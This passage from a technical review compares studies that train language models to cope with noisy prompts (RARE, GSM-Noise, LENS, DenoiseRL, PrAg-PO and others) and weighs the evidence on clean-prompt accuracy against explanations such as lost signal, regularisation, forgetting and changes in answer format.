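Lee and colleagues then trained three smaller models on questions about mathematics, code, science and other subjects. Some of the prompts were clean, and others contained distractors, helpful hints or both. They compared four methods:

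- Prompting asks the model to find the relevant information, without any training.
- Supervised fine-tuning trains it to reproduce the useful passage and the answer.
- An outcome reward pays for a correct final answer, as judged by another language model.
- RARE, short for Rationale-Aware Reward, adds a second reward when the model copies or paraphrases the useful passage between special tags.

The table gives AIME accuracy in percent with distractors, averaged over the three kinds.

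| Model | Untrained | Prompting | Supervised | Outcome reward | Outcome + RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16.5 | 13.2 | 10.6 | 26.9 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 29.5 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 32.6 | 35.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 58.4 | 57.2 | 35.5 | 55.5 | 57.3 |

Reinforcement learning helped the smallest model by about 10 points and did not help the largest. With only 30 problems, two scores near 50% must differ by about 25 points to be statistically significant if treated as independent samples, so none of these differences is conclusive alone. The largest model's 23-point loss after supervised fine-tuning is still probably real, because its scores fell on all 11 tests with every kind of distractor.

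The advantage of reinforcement learning is clearer in the averages over all 11 tests. Across the nine combinations of model and distractor, supervised fine-tuning lowered the average in eight, the outcome reward raised it in eight, and adding RARE gave a higher average than the outcome reward alone in all nine. But the largest reported gain looks like a miscalculation. Lee and colleagues give Qwen3-4B an average of 35.7 before training and 55.5 after RARE with random documents, but by their own formula the 11 scores after training average 44.6.

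RARE's advantage is smaller on AIME, perhaps because competition problems are self-contained, so there is no useful passage to find. Part of its advantage elsewhere may come from small groups, since Lee and colleagues sampled only three attempts per prompt. If a model solves a type of problem 20% of the time, all three attempts get the same outcome reward in about half of the groups, and those groups provide no training signal about correctness. RARE still gives the attempts different rewards if only some of them quote the right passage. Larger groups might therefore have reduced RARE's advantage over the outcome reward.

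The experiment's weak point is its evidence on clean accuracy. Lee and colleagues report that RARE raised clean accuracy, but they show this result only in a chart. They give no clean scores after supervised fine-tuning or after training with the outcome reward alone.

| Method | Clean accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Supervised | Not reported |
| Outcome reward | Not reported |
| Outcome + RARE | Higher than before, shown only in a chart |

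The scores before training are also hard to use because the Qwen scores conflict. With random documents, Qwen3-4B scores 60.0% in the benchmark results, but the training results give 18.7% for the same model before training. Its clean score of 82.7% is therefore not a safe baseline for the training. The DeepSeek model scored 41.0% on clean AIME problems, and its noisy scores before training are consistent throughout the paper.

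Lee and colleagues attribute the losses after supervised fine-tuning to catastrophic forgetting. That is plausible, but scores on noisy prompts alone can't show whether a model has forgotten mathematics or become easier to distract. They conclude that RARE helps on both clean and noisy prompts without a trade-off, and suggest that the clean examples in the training data explain part of the gain on clean prompts. A control trained on the same questions without distractors would show whether the noise increased or reduced that gain.

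### Restating the problem first

A model can also learn to clean up a problem before solving it. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GSM-Noise* on school mathematics problems altered to resemble real users' messy input. If Natalia's problem were misspelt and included a remark about her brother's stamps, a model might first write "48 clips in April, half as many in May, find the total" and then solve that version.

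Noise harmed open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen more than closed models. Having the models restate the problem improved results by 2–12% with prompting alone, 4–13% after supervised fine-tuning and 3–25% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning had the largest gain, but the ranges overlap, so it may not have been the best choice for every model. Prompting had the smallest maximum gain, but it cannot cause forgetting.

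The abstract of *GSM-Noise* gives no scores on clean problems, so these gains do not show whether the training lowered accuracy on them. Restating a problem could lower accuracy on clean problems even if the model has lost no ability, because a restatement can drop a condition such as "at most".

A bad rewrite of a prompt can severely reduce coding accuracy. Yang and colleagues had a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model clean up noisy programming prompts before smaller models answered them. On prompts that had been reworded before the cleanup, scores fell from 69.5% to 56.1% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on HumanEval and from 46.6% to 0.2% for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B on MBPP. The fall to almost zero suggests that the cleanup removed something every program needed, such as the name of the function.

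### Code training without unit tests

Yang and colleagues' own method uses rewritten prompts only during training. It adapts a model to noisy test prompts without seeing any solutions or running any unit tests. For each prompt, the method follows these steps:

1. The model rewrites the noisy prompt to remove errors. If the length changes by more than half, the method discards the rewrite and keeps the noisy prompt.
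2. The model writes 64 programs from the resulting prompt. The method groups programs that have the same structure, ignoring differences in variable names and layout, and takes one from the largest group as the target.
3. The model writes 32 programs from the original noisy prompt. Half of each program's reward depends on its similarity to the target, a quarter on whether the output contains a code block, and a quarter on avoiding repetition.
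4. GRPO updates the model with these rewards.

This differs from rewarding a correct answer. Suppose the target is correct and one attempt copies it almost exactly but has "<" where it needs "<=". With a similarity of 0.95 and full marks for the other parts, the wrong program gets a reward of 0.975. A correct program written differently, with a similarity of 0.4, gets 0.70.

The target is often wrong too. With DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and misspelt HumanEval prompts, Yang and colleagues found that 54.3% of the targets passed the unit tests, compared with 44.9% of individual programs. Voting therefore selects better programs than random choice would, but nearly half of the updates train the model towards a program that fails.

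Even so, accuracy rose in all 27 combinations of three models, three test sets and three kinds of noise. The average gain was 4.0 points for the smallest model, 3.5 for the middle one and 3.0 for the largest. The table shows pass@1 (%) on noisy HumanEval prompts before and after training.

| Model | Typos | Replaced words | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 53.0 → 55.5 | 54.3 → 59.1 | 56.1 → 62.2 |
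| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 62.8 → 68.3 | 64.0 → 67.1 | 66.5 → 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 79.9 → 81.7 | 81.7 → 82.9 | 69.5 → 72.0 |

The largest gain in this table is 10 problems out of 164, which could be chance in a single comparison. The consistent direction of the results is better evidence, although the comparisons reuse the same problems. The gains here are relative to the original model, whereas Liu and colleagues measured their half-point gain from supervised training on noisy code instructions against a control trained on clean instructions. The two results therefore do not show that reinforcement learning works better.

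Yang and colleagues' results on clean prompts help fill in the missing control. The small model's score on clean LeetCode problems rose from 5.6% to 8.3%, in addition to its gains on clean HumanEval and MBPP mentioned earlier. These gains appear to come from running the method on the clean prompts themselves. If so, they show what the same training does without noise, but not how a model trained on noisy prompts performs on clean ones.

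The comparison suggests that much of the improvement has little to do with noise. On HumanEval, training on clean prompts raised accuracy on clean prompts by 3.1 points, and training on misspelt prompts raised accuracy on misspelt prompts by 2.5. The gap between clean and misspelt prompts was 11.0 points before training and 11.6 after. The gap narrowed from 9.7 to 8.0 points for prompts with replaced words and from 7.9 to 4.9 for reworded prompts, but these changes amount to a few problems.

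The method also worked in C++ and JavaScript, where it compared programs only by their text. The small model's score on misspelt prompts rose from 40.4% to 46.0% in C++ and from 52.8% to 54.0% in JavaScript. Its score on clean prompts rose by 1.9 points in C++ and 5.0 points in JavaScript.

### Losses in GPT-5-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5

The models that Yang and colleagues trained are far weaker than the best closed models, which have less to gain from such training. Even so, some of the closed models' losses on noisy HumanEval prompts, tabulated earlier, are too large to attribute to chance. GPT-5-Codex solved 12 fewer problems when the prompts contained typos, and also 12 fewer when words were replaced. It had failed only four problems on clean prompts, so it could have newly solved at most four on noisy ones. Even then, it would have failed 16 that it had solved before, and a split of 16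 to four is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.01).

The evidence is weaker for Claude Opus 4.5. It solved five fewer problems when the prompts contained typos, which could be chance. It solved six fewer when they were reworded, which is statistically significant only if it solved none of the reworded problems that it had failed in their original form. Both models are now some way behind the best available, so these figures may overstate how sensitive current models are.

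### Varied templates and deleted words

Two other methods for mathematics were evaluated on clean problems against a model that had ordinary reinforcement learning on the same training problems, a comparison the experiments above lack. Neither evaluation included misspelt problems.

Lu (2026), in *Master's Project Report*, describes PrAg-PO, which varies the instructions around a problem but not the problem itself. For each training problem, the method picks one of 13 templates (35 for one of the models). With one template, the model is told to work in free form, with another to put its reasoning and answer between separate tags, and with another to check its finished solution. All eight attempts at a problem use the same template, so differences in reward reflect the attempts and not the instructions. The model receives one reward for the right answer and another for following the requested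 format.

Lu trained three small models on 8,523 problems from MATH and tested them on competition and university-level mathematics using each model's default template. The controls used a single template with GRPO or its variant DAPO. DAPO is the closer control because PrAg-PO makes the same main changes to GRPO. The table shows accuracy in percent over all the test questions.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | DAPO | PrAg-PO |
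|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.4 | 48.4 | 49.6 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 53.5 | 56.5 | 57.6 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32.9 | 54.1 | 60.7 | 62.0 |

Varying the template, as PrAg-PO does, did not lower clean accuracy and may have raised it. With roughly 1,500 questions, a difference must be about 3.5 points to be statistically significant, and only PrAg-PO's 4.7-point advantage over DAPO on the DeepSeek model exceeds that. Training with a single template broke down after roughly 400 to 1,500 steps, while PrAg-PO kept improving past 2,000 in at least one model. Lu tested each model repeatedly during training and reported its best results, which favours PrAg-PO because it improved for longer and so had more chances at a high score.

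Without the reward for format, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not follow the varied instructions, scored lower and broke down at about 1,500 training steps. With the reward, accuracy was similar across templates. Lu does not give the same comparison for the single-template controls, so it is unclear how much of this consistency came from PrAg-PO.

LENS takes the opposite approach and deletes words that seem to get in the way. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Less Noise, More Voice*, apply it to problems that a model solves in fewer than half of its eight attempts. They give each token $t$ in the prompt the score

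$$S(t) = \left|\log \pi_\theta(t \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(t \mid s)\right|,$$

where $s$ is the text before it, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. LENS deletes the 1% to 5% of tokens with the highest scores and has the model try the shortened problem eight times. If it does better, successful attempts at the shortened problem replace failed attempts at the original. The update then trains the model to produce those solutions from the original prompt, so it still has to cope with the distracting words.

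Suppose a model fails the misspelt Natalia problem eight times out of eight, then solves it five times out of eight after LENS deletes "slels". Under ordinary GRPO, the model learns nothing from the eight failures. With LENS, the group contains five correct solutions, each weighted +0.77, and three wrong ones, each weighted −1.29. The model therefore has successful attempts to learn from, which hard noisy problems otherwise don't provide.

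The score measures how much training has changed the model's prediction of a token, not whether the problem needs it, so LENS could delete a number or the word "half". The answer check offers some protection, because removing essential information will rarely make a model more successful. Guo and colleagues found that deletion improved results for only about a fifth of prompts.

They trained five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on seven sets of mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

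| Model | Untrained | GRPO | LENS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.1 | 24.0 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 23.7 | 30.5 | 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 | 40.8 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.7 | 44.4 | 49.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2 | 49.5 | 53.4 |

LENS beat GRPO by an average of 3.5 points across the five models. The published average of 3.88 covers only three of them. Some of the gain may come from LENS's extra attempts at hard problems. When GRPO made twice as many attempts at every problem, LENS's advantage on Qwen3-8B shrank from 3.8 points to 1.3, though on Qwen3-4B it stayed at 4.6.

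The distracting tokens in this experiment were mostly ordinary words in well-written problems, and Guo and colleagues did not add noise to any test. Their results show that training a model to ignore such words can accompany better mathematics, but not that the model handles typos or irrelevant sentences any better.

### Tests outside the training task

Most of these experiments test a model on the kind of task it was trained on. Lu trained and tested on mathematics, and Yang and colleagues trained on the test prompts themselves. Such results can show a loss of accuracy on clean prompts for the trained task, but not damage to other abilities. Lee and colleagues included code in their training data, but none of their 11 tests involves writing a program from a description.

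Guo and colleagues provide the best evidence on abilities that the training did not target. They tested three of their models, trained only on mathematics, on four benchmarks of science and general reasoning. Models trained with LENS averaged 1.8 points higher than those trained with GRPO, and both groups scored above the untrained models. For Qwen3-8B, the average rose from 33.1% without training to 39.9% with GRPO and 42.4% with LENS. The researchers did not test coding.

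Yang and colleagues trained their small model on noisy HumanEval prompts and tested it on noisy LeetCode problems. It solved two or three more of the 180 problems than before, depending on the kind of noise. The test shows no harm, but both tasks involve writing Python, and the model scored 5% or less before training, so its score could not have fallen far.

They also wrote 57 programming requests with real defects, such as missing or contradictory requirements, which a model that had learned to ignore oddities in a prompt might handle worse. With GPT-5 as the judge, the trained model passed eight and the untouched model six. Training raised the model's score for dealing with the defect itself only from 1.49 to 1.61 out of 5. It did not visibly make the model more careless about defective requests, but it barely taught the model to point them out.

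## Explanations for the differing results

Adding noise to the training prompts lowered the scores of Liu and colleagues' code models on clean problems by about one point and barely changed the scores of Alajrami and colleagues' models on clean mathematics problems. CoIPO raised one model's GSM8K score by nine points. Plain DPO, which used no noise, lowered another model's GSM8K score by 61 points.

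At least four explanations are possible. A model that learns to ignore small changes in a prompt may also ignore changes that matter. Noise may keep a model from learning accidental details of its training data, an effect called regularisation. Training on material other than mathematics and code may make a model forget those skills, whether or not the prompts are noisy. Training may also change the format of the answers, and so how a test program marks them. These explanations imply different results for a control model trained on clean prompts.

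| Explanation | Control against untouched model | Noise-trained model against control |
|---|---|---|
| Lost signal | No prediction | Lower on clean prompts, higher on noisy ones |
| Regularisation | No prediction | Higher on clean prompts, mainly when data are scarce |
| Forgetting | Lower on abilities the training left out | About the same |
| Format | Higher or lower, depending on the marking rule | About the same |

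### Lost signal

A model that has learned to treat "freinds" and "friends" alike might also start to treat 48 and 84 alike, or "<" and "<=". Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that robustness and accuracy can conflict, using a simple classification task. Each example belongs to class $y = +1$ or $y = -1$ with equal probability, and has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

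$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1).$$

With $p$ = 0.95, the strong feature is right 95% of the time. With $\eta$ = 0.03, each weak feature points to the right class only 51% of the time. But the average of $d$ = 10,000 weak features has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier therefore relies on the weak features.

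If an adversary who knows the class shifts every feature by 0.06 in the wrong direction, the mean of the average becomes $-0.03y$, and its sign is right only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature keeps its sign because its magnitude falls from 1 to no less than 0.94. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is therefore right 95% of the time with or without the attack, but its clean accuracy is 5 points lower than the ordinary classifier's.

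More generally, a classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has an accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$ under attack. The attack makes a typical example of one class look like a rare example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier can't tell the two apart, so if it classifies the attacked example correctly, it misclassifies the rare clean one. With $p$ = 0.95, such attacked examples are 19 times as common as the clean examples they resemble, so a classifier that misclassifies 1% of clean examples can classify at most 19% of attacked examples correctly.

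This argument applies only loosely to prompt noise, because accidental typos are not chosen to mislead. If the shifts of 0.06 went up or down at random, they would almost cancel out in the average, which would still have the right sign 99.9% of the time. Training on that noise would not lead a classifier to abandon the weak features. The details that determine the answer to a mathematics problem are also more like the strong feature than the weak ones. Natalia's total depends entirely on "48" and "half", and noise that leaves them intact does not teach a model to ignore them.

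Noise that changes the numbers in a problem can change the correct answer. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) write in *DenoiseRL* that altering a problem statement "usually invalidates its ground-truth answer". That is too strong for a typo in "friends", but it is right when 48 becomes 84. If the training answer stays at 72, it is wrong for the noisy problem.

Wrong answers in the training data do far more damage than typos. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compared models trained on each with models trained on clean data, and tested them all on clean prompts. The table shows accuracy for judging sentiment and F1 for answering questions about a passage, with 40% noise in the training data.

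| Model and task | Clean training | Typos in inputs | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, sentiment | 91.3 | 90.9 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2-0.5B, sentiment | 94.4 | 94.2 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | 94.1 | 94.1 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2-0.5B, questions | 68.0 | 69.6 | 49.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, questions | 85.7 | 83.7 | 73.9 |

The wrong answers were reversed labels or answers to other questions, so they probably did more harm than a few swapped digits would. Still, the results are a good reason to keep numbers and operators intact when adding noise to training problems.

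Experiments with images also suggest that accidental changes differ from adversarial ones. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an image model on ordinary pictures and tested it throughout training. On one data set, its accuracy on unaltered pictures reached about 90% within 1,000 steps. Its robustness to adversarially altered pictures rose to about 25% by step 400, then fell to about 10% as training continued. Accuracy on pictures in an unfamiliar style, such as sketches, closely followed accuracy on unaltered pictures. Ordinary typos are probably more like a change of style than an attack.

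The evidence from text classifiers is weak. Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, trained BERT to detect hate speech, then political bias, then gender bias. When adversarial examples made up a tenth of the training data, accuracy on unaltered text right after each stage was 2.3, 0.2 and 2.2 points lower than without them. Each task had only 1,000 test examples, so these differences could be due to chance. Accuracy under attack, measured at the same points, improved on only one of the three tasks.

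Among the experiments on prompt noise, the full-precision CodeLlama result best fits the predicted trade-off, since the model lost accuracy on clean prompts and gained it on noisy ones. DeepSeek-Coder lost accuracy on both, which a trade-off cannot explain. Training on more noise should also reduce clean accuracy further, but in Alajrami and colleagues' experiments, clean GSM8K scores did not fall steadily as the share of noisy instructions rose from 0% to 100%.

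A direct test would use pairs of problems that differ in one important detail. *GSM-PLUS* already contains problems with changed numbers and new answers, and a model that had learned to ignore such changes would give the original problem's answer. None of the experiments described here tested a noise-trained model this way. The closest used Yang and colleagues' set of 57 defective programming requests, and training did not make their model visibly more careless on these.

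### Noise as regularisation

A model overfits when it learns details of its training examples that do not hold elsewhere. Regularisation discourages this, often by penalising large weights. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) showed that adding small random noise to a model's inputs during training has the same effect as such a penalty.

The result is easy to derive for a linear model, which predicts a target $t$ from inputs $x$ as $w \cdot x$. Add noise $\xi$ to the inputs, with a mean of zero and a variance of $s^2$ in each input, independent of the others. The average squared error is then

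$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot(x+\xi)-t)^2\big] = (w\cdot x-t)^2 + 2(w\cdot x-t)\,\mathbb{E}[w\cdot\xi] + \mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot\xi)^2\big].$$

The middle term is zero because the noise averages to zero. In the last term, the products of noise in different inputs also average to zero, which leaves $s^2 w_i^2$ for each input $i$. The error is therefore

$$(w\cdot x-t)^2 + s^2|w|^2,$$

which is the ordinary squared error plus a penalty on large weights.

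Suppose two inputs and the target always have the same value. Without noise, the weights (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) all predict the target perfectly. With $s^2$ = 0.1, their penalties are 0.1, 0.05 and 1.3, so training with noise favours spreading the weight evenly over both inputs. A language model might likewise learn to draw on several words that carry the same information, so that a typo in one does little harm.

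The penalty can also reduce accuracy on clean inputs. If a model has a single input whose average square is 1, and the target equals that input, the best weight is 1 without noise and $1/(1+s^2)$, or 0.91, with it. Predictions for clean inputs are then 9% too small. When data are scarce, this error may be smaller than the overfitting it prevents, but with plenty of data it only reduces accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained image models against adversarial changes. This training raised accuracy on clean images when there were few training images, especially of handwritten digits, but lowered it with the full data sets.

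For nonlinear models, Bishop derived a penalty on how steeply the output changes with each input. That derivation assumes the noise is small, averages to zero and is uncorrelated between inputs. Typos and deleted words meet none of these conditions well. A typo replaces one token with several different ones, which is not a small change, and no opposite typo balances it. Deleting a word removes information and shifts the position of every later word.

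Alajrami and colleagues cite Bishop's result as a reason to expect noisy instructions to help, but they made only one light pass over the training data, which probably caused little overfitting. CodeLlama should have benefited more, because Liu and colleagues trained it for five passes at a high learning rate. Instead, noise lowered its score on clean prompts at both levels of precision.

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* does not show a consistent benefit on sentiment, questions and translation either. The paper states that typos mostly improved performance, but its scores rose in only 12 of 27 comparisons with clean training. The largest gain, from 35.5 to 44.0 for GPT-2 on questions, may be a misprint, since the scores at lower noise levels were 35.3 and 34.9.

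Regularisation fits Lu's PrAg-PO results better, since the model kept improving for longer when trained with varied templates than with a single one. Varying the template also leaves the problem itself unchanged, so little signal can be lost.

Xu and colleagues kept the problem intact too, but added noise to the reasoning. They had a small model write wrong solutions to MATH problems, then gave a larger model each problem with the opening lines of a wrong solution. For Natalia's problem, the opening might be "In May she sells 48 × 2 = 96 clips", and the larger model has to recover from the mistake to reach 72. The larger model earns a reward for the right final answer. Its training excludes the tokens of the opening, so it does not learn to write such mistakes itself.

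The method, DenoiseRL, adjusts the length of each opening to the model's ability. If $\rho$ is the fraction of the wrong solution to show and $a$ is the share of 16 attempts that succeed, the next fraction is

$$\rho' = \rho + 0.2\,(a - 0.75),$$

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 0.5. If all 16 attempts succeed, the next opening contains another 5% of the wrong solution. If only eight succeed, it contains 5% less.

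The table gives average accuracy in percent on four sets of clean competition problems.

| Model | GRPO | DenoiseRL with GRPO | DAPO | DenoiseRL with DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.7 | 50.1 | 47.1 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.1 | 52.4 | 50.6 | 53.3 |

All four differences favour DenoiseRL, though two of the sets have only 30 problems each. Qwen3-4B scored 48.2% with random tokens as the opening, still above plain GRPO. This is consistent with regularisation, since random tokens contain no mistake to learn from. But plain GRPO also lacked adaptive difficulty and did not replace problems once their difficulty had settled, so the gain may come from better-chosen training problems and difficulty levels. Openings from correct solutions lowered the score to 42.5%, which suggests that practice at recovering from mistakes also matters. The experiment did not test misspelt problems.

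### Forgetting

Training on any material can weaken abilities that the material does not exercise, because different abilities share parameters. Let $g_{\text{train}}$ be the gradient of the training loss and $g_{\text{maths}}$ the gradient of the loss on mathematics problems. After a training step of size $c$, the mathematics loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{maths}} \approx -c\, g_{\text{train}}\cdot g_{\text{maths}} + \frac{c^2}{2}\, g_{\text{train}}^{\top} H\, g_{\text{train}},$$

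where the matrix $H$ describes how sharply the mathematics loss curves. If the training examples and the mathematics problems call for similar changes, the product of the gradients is positive and mathematics improves. If they call for opposite changes, it gets worse. The term with $H$ is usually harmful to a model that is already good at mathematics, and it grows with the square of the step size, so a step ten times as large does a hundred times the damage.

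Noise affects this only by changing $g_{\text{train}}$, so clean and noisy versions of the same data should cause similar forgetting. Turbal and colleagues' results for hate speech fit that prediction. After BERT trained on the two other tasks, its accuracy fell from 78.1% to 69.9% with ordinary training and from 75.8% to 69.8% with adversarial examples in the training data, so both versions ended up almost equal. On political bias, however, accuracy fell by 7.1 points after ordinary training and by only 1.1 with adversarial examples. The adversarial examples did not make forgetting worse on either task, and may have reduced it.

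BERT is a small model, and Turbal and colleagues trained all its parameters. Most of the larger models in the experiments on prompt noise used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each selected matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank is 16, as in the CoIPO experiment, $B$ and $A$ together contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in $W$. This restricts how training can change the model, but its mathematics can still get worse because it calculates with $W'$. Turbal and colleagues suggest that forgetting may matter little with LoRA, because the original parameters stay frozen and the new ones contain no earlier learning to lose. Freezing the original parameters does ensure that a developer can recover the original model exactly by removing $BA$.

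LoRA training on the clean Dolly data lowered Llama-8B's GSM8K score by 5.8 points, about as much as training on the noisy versions, though the test was small. LoRA's low rank also does not reliably protect against bad training data. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* reports that when 40% of the sentiment labels were wrong, GPT-2 scored 75.5% after full fine-tuning and 73.9% after LoRA.

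Reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning because it reinforces answers that the model already produces. Supervised fine-tuning can train the model on wording to which it assigns a very low probability. A token with a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the supervised loss, compared with 0.7 for a token with a probability of 0.5, so unfamiliar answers can dominate the early updates.

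Lee and colleagues' results fit this account, since supervised fine-tuning mostly lowered their models' scores and reinforcement learning mostly raised them. However, all of those scores were on noisy prompts.

Xu and colleagues provide some evidence from clean prompts. They trained their models only on mathematics but also tested them on BBEH, a harder successor to the BBH reasoning tests.

| Model | Untrained (%) | GRPO (%) | DenoiseRL with GRPO (%) |
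|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.1 | 11.1 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1 | 10.6 | 15.4 |

The scores rose, but a score that starts at 4% cannot fall much, and base models like these often improve simply by learning to present an answer.

Forgetting should also have weakened mathematics and coding after CoIPO's training on very short answers, yet three of the four models improved on GSM8K. The training may have been too light to cause much forgetting, or a change of format may have hidden the loss. Forgetting also does not easily explain the 61-point drop after plain DPO, because that model trained on mathematics throughout. DPO's tendency to make right answers less likely is a better explanation.

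### Changes in format

A model's test score depends on both its ability and how its answers are marked. Suppose the model solves a share $a$ of the problems, and the test program recognises a share $r$ of those solutions and never accepts a wrong one. The score is then $S = ar$. A model trained on noisy prompts and a control trained on clean prompts should have similar values of $r$, but the untouched model may have a very different one. If training raises $r$ from 0.8 to 0.95 while $a$ stays at 0.9, the score rises from 72% to 85.5% with no change in ability. This could explain why some of the largest gains have come from comparisons with untouched models, while comparisons with clean-trained controls have mostly found differences of a point or two.

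Instruction training seems to change style more than knowledge. Lin and colleagues (2024), cited by Alajrami and colleagues, compared models' token probabilities before and after instruction training. Most of the changes affected stylistic tokens, such as transitional words, and the knowledge in the answers came from the original model.

CoIPO's results on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, also suggest that its GSM8K gains were not part of a general improvement. *Towards Self-Robust LLMs* reports four scores for each model, based on how closely the wording of its answers matches reference answers. Of the 12 scores for the Qwen models, nine fell, two rose and one stayed the same. The largest fall was 2.8 points, which could be due to chance. The same training raised these models' GSM8K scores by 4 to 9 points.

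Experimenters could put solved examples in the prompt to show the model how to lay out its working. This could help them tell whether a score fell because of the format of the answers or the model's ability. If the score recovers, the model had not forgotten how to solve the problems.

### How the explanations fit the experiments

The table shows changes in percentage points on clean prompts. Each change is relative to the experiment's control or, if there was none, to the model before the training. The mathematics column uses GSM8K, except for Lu and DenoiseRL, where it uses averages over harder problems. The last column is a judgement, because few of the experiments could distinguish between the explanations.

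| Experiment | Training data | Control | Parameters (billions) | Mathematics | Code | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Self-Robust LLMs* | Noisy language questions | None | 7–72 | −0.9 to +9.1 | −2.8 to +6.8 | Format |
| Alajrami and colleagues, full mixture | Noisy general requests | Clean-trained | 7–72 | −0.6 to +0.2 | Not tested | No clear effect |
| Alajrami and colleagues, Dolly | Noisy general requests | Clean-trained, itself down 5.8 | 8 | +0.5 | Not tested | Forgetting |
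| Liu and colleagues | Noisy programming requests | Clean-trained | 1–7 | Not tested | −2.4 to +0.4 | Lost signal, weakly |
| Yang and colleagues | Clean programming test prompts | None | 1.3 | Not tested | +3.1 to +3.8 | Format or practice |
| Lu | Mathematics, varied templates | DAPO, one template | 1.5–1.7 | +1.3 to +4.7 | Not tested | Regularisation |
| *DenoiseRL* | Mathematics, wrong openings | GRPO or DAPO | 4–8 | +1.3 to +3.4 | Not tested | Regularisation or practice |
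| Qu and colleagues, DPO | Chat preferences, no added noise | None | 8 | +2.3 to +5.8 | Not tested | Format |
| Qu and colleagues, ORPO | Chat preferences, no added noise | None | 8 | −14.7 to −4.9 | Not tested | Forgetting or format |
| *Full-Step-DPO*, plain DPO | Right and wrong solutions, no added noise | None | 7–8 | −61.0 to +0.9 | Not tested | Right answers losing probability |
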